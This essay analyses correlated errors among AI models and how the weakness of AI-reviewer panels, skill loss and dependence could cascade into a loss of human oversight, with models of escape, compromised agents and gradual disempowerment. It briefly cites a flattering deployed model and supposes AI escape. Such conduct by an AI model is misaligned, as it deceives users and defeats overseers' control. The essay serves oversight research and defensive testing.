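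A standard measure of supplier concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. If one supplier has 60 per cent of a market and four others have 10 per cent each, the sum is 0.40, which is also the chance that two randomly chosen customers share a supplier. With five equal suppliers, it is 0.20. The shares should be of critical tasks rather than of users.

Models from different suppliers can be more closely related than a count of suppliers suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two.

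Shared training data is even harder to trace, because developers keep the details private. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suspected that models' answers had become more alike because of shared data sources or training on text written by other models, but they couldn't test this. If developers train new models on older models' output, a mistake could spread through the market between models with no shared supplier or base model to show that they are connected.

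### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Shared errors are the easiest of these similarities to study from outside, since researchers only need to give several models the same test. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different base architectures.

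The questions may explain part of this. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models would tend to choose them. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

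Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on about 81 per cent of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is 0.46. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on about 33 per cent by chance, so 90 per cent agreement gives a similarity of 0.85. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

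Goel and colleagues measured how similar each of 130 models was to models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models were more alike. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model from Meta right 67 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

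Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Among six leading models, the average was 0.42 for pairs from different suppliers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. In this test, taking the second model from a different leading supplier did almost nothing to make errors more independent.

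This pattern may extend from models' answers to their actions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models in 64 market scenarios and removed the part of their trading that corrected mispriced assets. The remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of more capable models. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so this is weak evidence for a general trend.

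*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measured how far ten models' responses departed from a standard on 62 tasks, provides a counterexample. The departures of a group of weaker performers had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.36, which is still low. Capable models can evidently fail on different tasks, and a correlation from one kind of task may not hold for another.

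Comparisons with people need care too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Unlikely outcomes raise this correlation because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, which may have used questions with fewer unlikely outcomes.

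### Time is a river

Many questions have no correct answer, so researchers have to compare the models' answers directly. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and used software to score how similar the answers were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time was a river or a weaver.

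Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this comparison was too easy. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8, Jiang and colleagues' threshold for strong similarity. The original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Neither study collected answers from people for comparison.

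Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the models favour one idea. In their own test of 15 newer models from three suppliers, 80.5 per cent of the answers about time included a river. But less common ideas did appear, and changing the prompt produced more varied answers. An official who asks five models what could go wrong with a plan might get the same risk five times and take this for confirmation. The official could ask for unusual risks before concluding that the models have nothing else to offer.

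### Five reviewers, or one and a half

Suppose five AI reviewers check each change to important code, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their errors were independent, all five would miss a given fault with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now let the average correlation between any two reviewers' errors be 0.6. Statisticians use the design-effect formula to convert n correlated readings into an equivalent number of independent ones:

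n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation can never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Under this formula, the average verdict of the five reviewers varies about as much as the average of one and a half independent ones. The formula does not give the probability that all five miss a fault, and raising 0.1 to the power 1.5 would not give it either. In both of the following cases, each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults and every pair has a correlation of 0.6.

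| | Shared blind spot | One reviewer always catches it |
|---|---|---|
| All five miss the fault | 6.25% | 0% |
| At least three miss it | 6.3% | 10.7% |

In the first case, 6.25 per cent of faults are invisible to all the reviewers, and each reviewer independently misses 4 per cent of the rest. In the second, 10.7 per cent of faults are each caught by only one of the five reviewers, and which reviewer catches the fault varies. Another 7.3 per cent are each missed by only one reviewer.

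If a single objection is enough to block a change, the second panel catches every fault and the first misses one in sixteen. If the majority decides, the second panel does slightly worse than a single reviewer. Pairwise correlation is the same for both panels, so telling them apart requires counting how often all the reviewers fail together.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 suppliers all failed on the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 per cent, and the shortfall grew as Chen added more models. All the models also failed on 10 of 79 science questions when they had to write their own answers, but when the same questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each of them right, perhaps sometimes by guessing. Multiple-choice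 tests may therefore hide some of the failures that models share.

Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a wrong answer key or an overly strict automatic marker would make all the models seem to fail together. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern when nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges under the design-effect formula, and its majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. The answers counted as correct were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors were probably reasonable readings.

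For code review, a company could plant faults and count those that every reviewer misses. If there were none among 1,000 planted faults, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.3 per cent. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the company would need to find none among about 300,000. A claim that several AI reviewers make a serious oversight almost impossible will therefore usually rest on an untested assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent.

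### When one shared model is safer

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Critics often compare it to a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms share.

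When two firms hire in turn from the same pool, the first gains by using an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than its own evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next candidate on the same list instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own evaluator. At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but together they hire worse candidates than if both had used their own evaluators. A very accurate algorithm removes this problem because both firms then hire the best candidates available.

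Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the critics overstate their case. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one however many algorithms employers use. Bias may also be easier to find when every decision comes from a single ranking. They accept that different algorithms together hold more information than one, but note that a single system could combine them, if that proved practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly found a limit to the total loss in its model of a hiring market, and concluded that there was no grave risk there.

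Hiring is unusual, however, because a job that one applicant loses goes to another. Nothing similar limits how many faults reviewers miss or how many agencies fail. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. The expected number of failures is ten whether or not they share a model. If the faults are independent, more than a hundred agents would practically never fail in the same year. If a single flaw in a shared model causes the failures, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 agents fail together. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that adding agents does not dilute the shared risk. They also argue that a widely shared model can attract attackers, because the reward for breaking it grows with the number of agents that use it while the cost may stay the same.

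However, researchers can study one widely used model much more closely than fifty obscure ones, and its developer can fix a flaw in it everywhere at once, as OpenAI did with the overly flattering GPT-4o. If fifty organisations maintained their own models with the same flaw, each would have to find and fix it, and some would be slow.

Making a group of models more varied can also mean adding weaker ones. Chen tested 455 combinations of three models on a hard set of questions, and their majority verdict was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. When the models were of similar quality, combining different ones was about 3 points more accurate than asking the best one repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was still slightly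 less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves, but it outperformed them on a second set of questions.

How much variety among models helps depends on how many of them must fail to cause harm. If any reviewer on a panel can block a change, a faulty change gets through only when all of them miss the fault, so differences between reviewers are valuable. But one escaped model may be enough to cause a loss of control. If ten different models each had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one did would be 9.6 per cent. A government might therefore want few developers to build the most dangerous systems, but many different systems to check those systems for faults.

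### An indicator weighted by use

Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track correlations between models over time. The operators could do this with the answers they already collect. A better series for measuring resilience would cover the models that hospitals, banks and agencies use for critical work, and weight each model by its share of that work. Every few months, testers would give all the models the same private set of planted faults. They would report the share of faults that every model missed and the chance that two randomly chosen organisations would miss the same fault.

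The next table gives that last figure for models that each miss 10 per cent of faults, assuming that customers of the same supplier use the same model and so miss the same faults.

| | Correlation of 0.6 between suppliers | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier with 60%, four with 10% each | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Five suppliers with 20% each | 7.1% | 2.8% |

Breaking up the dominant supplier would barely reduce the risk if competitors' models make the same mistakes, but a regulator that tracked only market shares would record a large improvement.

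The test would need regular replacement as models improved, because a correlation estimated from only a few errors is imprecise. If two models each got 20 of 1,000 items wrong and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would share about ten errors. By chance, they could easily share as few as four or as many as sixteen, so the estimated correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

### Neither driver nor state

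Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, use the equation dx/dt = F(x, ρ) to describe a system that can tip, where x is the state variable and ρ the control parameter. Similarity between AI models fits most naturally into F, the rule for how the system responds. In the example of the ten hospitals, the state variable is the number with working defences and the control parameter is the sophistication of the attacks. Similarity determines whether the hospitals lose their defences one at a time or all at once. It could also act as a control parameter if it rose slowly while everything else stayed the same, but no one has shown that AI systems have a tipping threshold in similarity.

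Similarity between models can be measured well in the laboratory, but there is no consistent time series yet. The correlations that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues report come from different tasks and different models, so they can't be joined into a trend. It is also unknown how fast similarity changes. One release could make a leading model much less like its rivals, and one large customer changing supplier could alter the weight given to each model overnight.

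There is little sign that similarity between models returns to a stable level after a shock. It could plausibly reinforce itself, because developers use AI judges to choose training examples. If the judges favour models like themselves, training on their choices could make the next models more alike, and those models would become the next judges. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved less if the two were already similar. This could counteract the growth in similarity by giving developers a reason to look for different teachers. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

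High similarity between deployed models leaves people fewer options for correcting AI, though it does not prevent correction. For example, before a government withdrew a flawed model from hospitals, it would have to test whether the available replacements had the same flaw.

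## How one variable's failure could bring down the others

A hospital may have to keep using a flawed AI model for months while officials test replacements. Meanwhile, staff may check the model's output less and lose more of their skill, which makes the model harder to give up. Problems in one part of human control can therefore weaken the others. Researchers use the term "tipping cascade" for a sequence in which an abrupt change in one system pushes another past its threshold.

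### The links and the evidence for them

The main chain starts with AI capability. More capable AI produces more output, which leaves people less time to review each piece. As people review less and delegate more, they lose skill, which makes them depend more on AI. That dependence makes it harder to withdraw a model or return to an earlier version. If it becomes hard enough, faulty models stay in use. The chain could then become a loop, because faulty models give reviewers more errors to find.

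| Link | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI raises output | Output per developer rose sharply at the company He and colleagues studied and in public code projects | Good |
| More output reduces review | The share of changes with a substantive review fell by nearly half at that company, but coverage mostly held up in public projects | Mixed |
| More delegation weakens skill | Learners who delegate learn less, while studies of experienced doctors disagree | Good for learners, mixed for experts |
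| Less review weakens skill | Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect it | Untested |
| Weaker skill deepens dependence | Park and colleagues assume it, and less experienced developers lost the most output during Italy's ChatGPT ban | Weak |
| Dependence makes rollback costly | Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o | Weak |
| Costly rollback keeps faulty models in use | OpenAI replaced its overly flattering model within four days, which is a counterexample if anything | Untested |
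| Faulty models add to the work of review | Plausible, but nobody has measured it | Untested |

The evidence gets weaker along the chain, and there is almost none for the links closest to a point of no return. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Long chains are fragile arguments in any case. If each of the six steps from capability to faulty models had an independent 80 per cent chance of being strong enough, the whole chain would have only a 26 per cent chance.

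That calculation assumes there is only one route. A company that stops hiring for a role can become dependent on AI without any of its staff losing skill, so preventing skill loss would not necessarily prevent dependence.

Other links between the variables reduce the danger, and any estimate of it has to include them too. Incidents can lead to regulation, as bank failures led to deposit insurance, although the response often comes late. AI can improve checking, as Anthropic's review of past incidents suggested. Drills can preserve skill, but the evidence for this comes mainly from simulations by Park and colleagues.

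### How one jump moves another threshold

*Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2014) studies systems that each have a fold and affect one another, such as economies that trade or countries where a protest in one inspires a protest in another. In the model, the state of the first system adds to the forcing on the second, so a jump in the first abruptly changes that forcing, even if the second system's own control parameter stays the same.

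An example needs two systems that both follow

dx/dt = x − x³ + r

Each system starts in a lower state, which is healthy in this example. That state disappears when r passes 0.385, and x jumps to an upper state. The first system could stand for lapses in checking at a company, and the second for its staff's loss of skill.

Let the first system's parameter, r₁, rise slowly from 0, while the second system's, r₂, stays at 0.25. The second system also receives a push of 0.2 × (1 + x₁)/2 from the first. This push is zero at the start, when x₁ = −1.

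| r₁ | First system's recovery rate | Total forcing on the second | Second system's recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Just before the first jump | Nearly 0 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Just after the first jump | 3.00, in its new state | 0.47 | None, as the lower state has gone |

The second system must then follow the first, although its own parameter never changed. Someone who monitored only the second system would have seen its recovery rate fall by less than a fifth. With one reading per unit of time, its lag-one autocorrelation would have risen from 0.33 to 0.41, and it would take about 1,200 readings at the start and as many at the end for that rise to equal two standard errors. A clear warning was available from the first system, but only to someone who was monitoring it and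 knew that the two were linked.

### Three kinds of cascade

Klose, Wunderling and colleagues used the same kind of link in *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021) and found three patterns, depending on how close the second system already was to its threshold. Varying r₂ in the example reproduces all three.

| r₂ | Second system's recovery rate at the start | Just before the first jump | What the second system does |
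|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.51 | 1.35 | Stays in its lower state, but recovers at a rate of only 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.90 | Follows after a delay |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.14 | Jumps almost together with the first |

Klose and colleagues call the first pattern a two-phase cascade. The second system tips only if the driver, r₁, keeps rising, in this case to about 1.1, so people can still prevent the second jump by holding r₁ steady. They also get a warning, because the second system suddenly recovers much more slowly from disturbances, but recovery can slow in a similar way when no second jump is coming.

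The second pattern, a domino cascade, has no such pause. The first jump is enough to cause the second, and the usual indicators for the second system stay nearly flat beforehand. In the third pattern, a joint cascade, the second system is already recovering slowly before r₁ begins to rise.

With a link of 0.2, the first jump brings down any second system whose r₂ lies between about 0.17 and 0.34, a range that Brummitt and colleagues call the synchronizing window. Halving the link moves the window to 0.28 to 0.36, so the system at 0.25 is then safe. Weakening a link can therefore prevent a cascade even when nobody can stop the first system from tipping.

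Brummitt and colleagues also found that a cascade of jumps can skip a system. Suppose the second system has r₂ = 0.10 and pushes a third system, at 0.37, through a link of the same strength. When the first system jumps, the second shifts slightly but stays in its lower state. That shift raises the forcing on the third system from 0.378 to 0.393, enough to tip it. The Arab Spring protests seemed to skip some countries in this way, though most spread locally. For AI, a collapse in checking might reduce an agency's skill only slightly, but enough to tip its dependence on AI. Someone who waited for each variable to collapse in turn would miss this.

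### How long there is to respond

In the domino example, the second system takes time to cross over. If the first jump is instantaneous and people cut the link within about 4.7 units of time, the second system returns to its healthy state. If they can't cut the link but can reduce the forcing by 0.1, they have only about 3.3 units. A reduction of 0.05 would fail no matter how early it came. Reversing the first jump is much harder because hysteresis means r₁ would have to fall below −0.385.

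Klose and colleagues conclude that people can hardly stop a domino cascade once it starts. This is true if people control only the first system's driver, but the example shows that a group that controls the link between the systems still has some time to stop it.

The earlier paper *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (Klose, Karle and colleagues, 2019) includes negative links, in which a jump in the first system makes the second harder to tip. An AI incident that prompts regulation could have this effect. For example, if checking failed at one company and regulators responded by requiring manual practice everywhere, that requirement would protect skill at other companies.

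But if one time unit in the example is a month, a rule that reduces the forcing by 0.1 has to take effect within about three months, and few regulators work that fast. AI checks can respond within minutes. Drills avoid the delay because they build skill beforehand, which lowers r₂ and can move the second system out of the dangerous range.

### Accumulative existential risk

Linked failures of this kind might end in what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls an accumulative catastrophe. In this scenario, many smaller AI disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly.

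Her example is set in 2040. By then, AI has spread manipulation and surveillance, damaged trust, destabilised the economy and infringed people's rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard for governments to restore order or work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout does so much damage because the earlier problems have left each system less able to support the others.

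This is close to tipping-point theory, where a shock that a system could once have survived is enough to tip it. If Kasirzadeh is right, societies should take longer to recover from smaller crises before the final one, and researchers could test this prediction.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. This explains how the damage could spread, but most economies recovered from the pandemic's initial shock within a few years. An argument for permanent collapse would also have to show that the means of recovery fail, leaving survivors unable to rebuild. This is one of the separate steps that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for.

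A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and that a simpler model would leave out real dangers. She is probably right about the monitoring, but she gives no measurable threshold, and she acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which signals would show that one was near.

### Gradual disempowerment

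The account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) needs no triggering disaster. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI replaced most human work, these systems could keep running with much less reason to serve human interests.

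Kulveit and colleagues expect a failure in one system to worsen failures in the others, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win more favourable rules and then replace more workers. People who resisted would lose out to competitors who didn't.

These systems can restrain one another, as when governments regulate companies or voters replace governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such restraints can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could protect the incomes of people who have lost their jobs by taxing AI companies and giving them the money. This would turn an economic problem into a political one, because those people would then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

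This is a good reason not to rely on a single restraint, but it doesn't prove that restraints fail together. A state that funds its citizens can still hold elections, and the outcome depends on how well its political institutions work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also differs from Kasirzadeh's account in predicting that human influence could decline a little every year without any jump. Early-warning statistics would then show nothing, although the loss might be just as permanent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws part of this process as a flowchart in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic needs. Such a chart is useful for finding places to intervene, but it doesn't show how strong the links are.

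### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts treat people too much like onlookers, and that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters demanded rules on AI through their union. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters.

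He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Because of these differences, a cascade may not tip every country at once. A country that adopted AI slowly would still have people who could do the work and teach others.

Jedlička overstates how one-sided the two accounts are. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect AI surveillance and policing to make both less effective. Kasirzadeh writes about the point at which restraining feedback can no longer contain the damage. The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the restraints are, and neither measures them.

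The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Resistance could also provoke a stronger defence of AI from people whose jobs and investments depend on it. He suggests that the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity. Such an upheaval might slow AI down or set off a cascade.

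### Containment or runaway in finance

Finance is one sector where researchers have written equations for such a contest. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that failures in widely shared models or software interfaces could spread through the financial system. Nagaraj and Lee, at the Federal Reserve, add that agents could fail together even if they used different models. If agents defer to one another more under stress, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. A compromised agent might also persuade others to take harmful actions, so cutting the technical connections between them is not always enough.

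The last chapter of their monograph models a race between attackers and defenders who both use AI. Let a be the attackers' capability and P the amount of prevention in place, such as revoked passwords, deleted tools and hard limits on what agents can do. Then

da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa

- μ is the rate at which the attackers' capability would grow if there were no prevention or decay.
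- δ is the rate at which capability decays without upkeep.
- θ is how strongly prevention slows the attackers down.
- π is how fast defenders add prevention.
- ξ is how fast each unit of capability opens up new weaknesses.

The equations have one equilibrium, which is unstable. A line through it separates containment, where prevention builds up and the attackers' capability eventually shrinks, from runaway, where attackers find new weaknesses faster than defenders can remove them.

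The dividing line can be calculated for any set of values. With μ = 2 and the other four constants equal to 1, all invented for illustration, the results are

| Prevention at the start (P) | Highest starting capability that defenders can contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.32 |

If defenders start with no prevention but add it twice as fast, the limit rises from 0.41 to 1.09. A head start and a faster pace can therefore partly substitute for each other.

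The model contains a point of no return but no fold. The system has no stable balance point on either side of the line, so there is no recovery rate whose slowing could serve as a warning. An observer would have to estimate a and P directly to work out which side of the line the system was on. Nagaraj and Lee say that all their numbers are illustrative and that estimating such quantities from real data is the main unsolved problem.

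They also compare two ways of spending money on defence. Detection has to keep up with the attackers, so its total cost, in today's money, is proportional to 1/(d − g), where d is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the attackers' capability. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, an increase in g from 5 to 9 per cent makes detection five times as expensive. Removing a dangerous option, such as an agent's power to make irreversible payments, has a one-off cost that doesn't depend on g. This favours removal wherever a bank can do without the option, but some agents are useful because they can make payments.

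### What to monitor

Review, skill and dependence could each look normal when monitored separately before a cascade, so an organisation also needs to monitor how they move together. In the two-system example, if both systems receive equally strong but unrelated random shocks, the correlation between the systems is 0.02 at r₁ = 0. It rises to 0.09 at r₁ = 0.35 and 0.19 at r₁ = 0.38, because the first system's fluctuations become larger and last longer, and more of them reach the second system.

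Detecting this signal also requires many readings. With fifty, the standard error of a correlation of 0.19 would be about 0.2, and even with five hundred it would be about 0.06. A new model release could also raise the correlation by changing how people review and delegate in the same week, even if neither affected the other. Organisations could separate these explanations by introducing new models to teams at different times.

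Transmitted fluctuations can also cause false alarms. Fang and colleagues describe simulations in which autocorrelation and variance rose in the second system while it was still far from its own threshold. They also report a large test on real plant and animal populations, where rising variance gave a correct warning in only 9 per cent of cases and a false alarm in 53 per cent. Autocorrelation did little better, with 13 per cent correct warnings and 47 per cent false alarms. These statistics alone are not enough to justify withdrawing an AI system.

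Recovery may be slowest when several variables are disturbed together. Suppose that excess delegation and lost skill would each shrink at a rate of 1 if the other stayed normal, but that each also pushes the other up with a strength of 0.8. If a shock raises both equally, they recover at a rate of only 0.2, a fifth of the rate for either alone. If it raises one and lowers the other equally, they recover at a rate of 1.8. A company that tested delegation while holding skill constant, or the reverse, would miss the slow recovery. It would learn more from a drill that covers both, such as one in which a team loses its AI just after several experts have moved to other work.

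Finding such combinations requires collecting the measurements in one place. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data. Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and AI's role in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. A hospital or bank could start more practically with weekly figures on delegation and review for each team, plus regular skill tests and timed rollbacks on the same teams. Even then, the strength of most links would be a guess. Fang and colleagues note that climate models of cascades still rely heavily on expert judgement for the strength of their links, even though those links are mostly physical processes that scientists have studied for decades.

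It also matters which stabilising link is most likely to fail. Suppose each one-point fall in review would, without these links, cause a further fall of 1.2 points after one pass round the loop. If AI checking reduces this feedback by 0.3 and people's reactions to incidents reduce it by another 0.2, the feedback is 0.7, and an initial fall of one point grows to about 3.3 points in total and stops. Without the reactions to incidents, the feedback is 0.9 and the total is 10 points. If AI checking fails instead, the feedback is 1.0 and the decline no longer stops by itself.

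AI checking is the more important of the two stabilising links in this example, but it fails when people need it if the checker shares a flaw with the model it checks. People react to incidents only if someone notices the harm, and they are less likely to notice a flaw that the checker misses. One flaw could therefore disable both links, so a company should test them together by planting an error that its AI reviewer is known to miss and seeing whether anyone else finds it.
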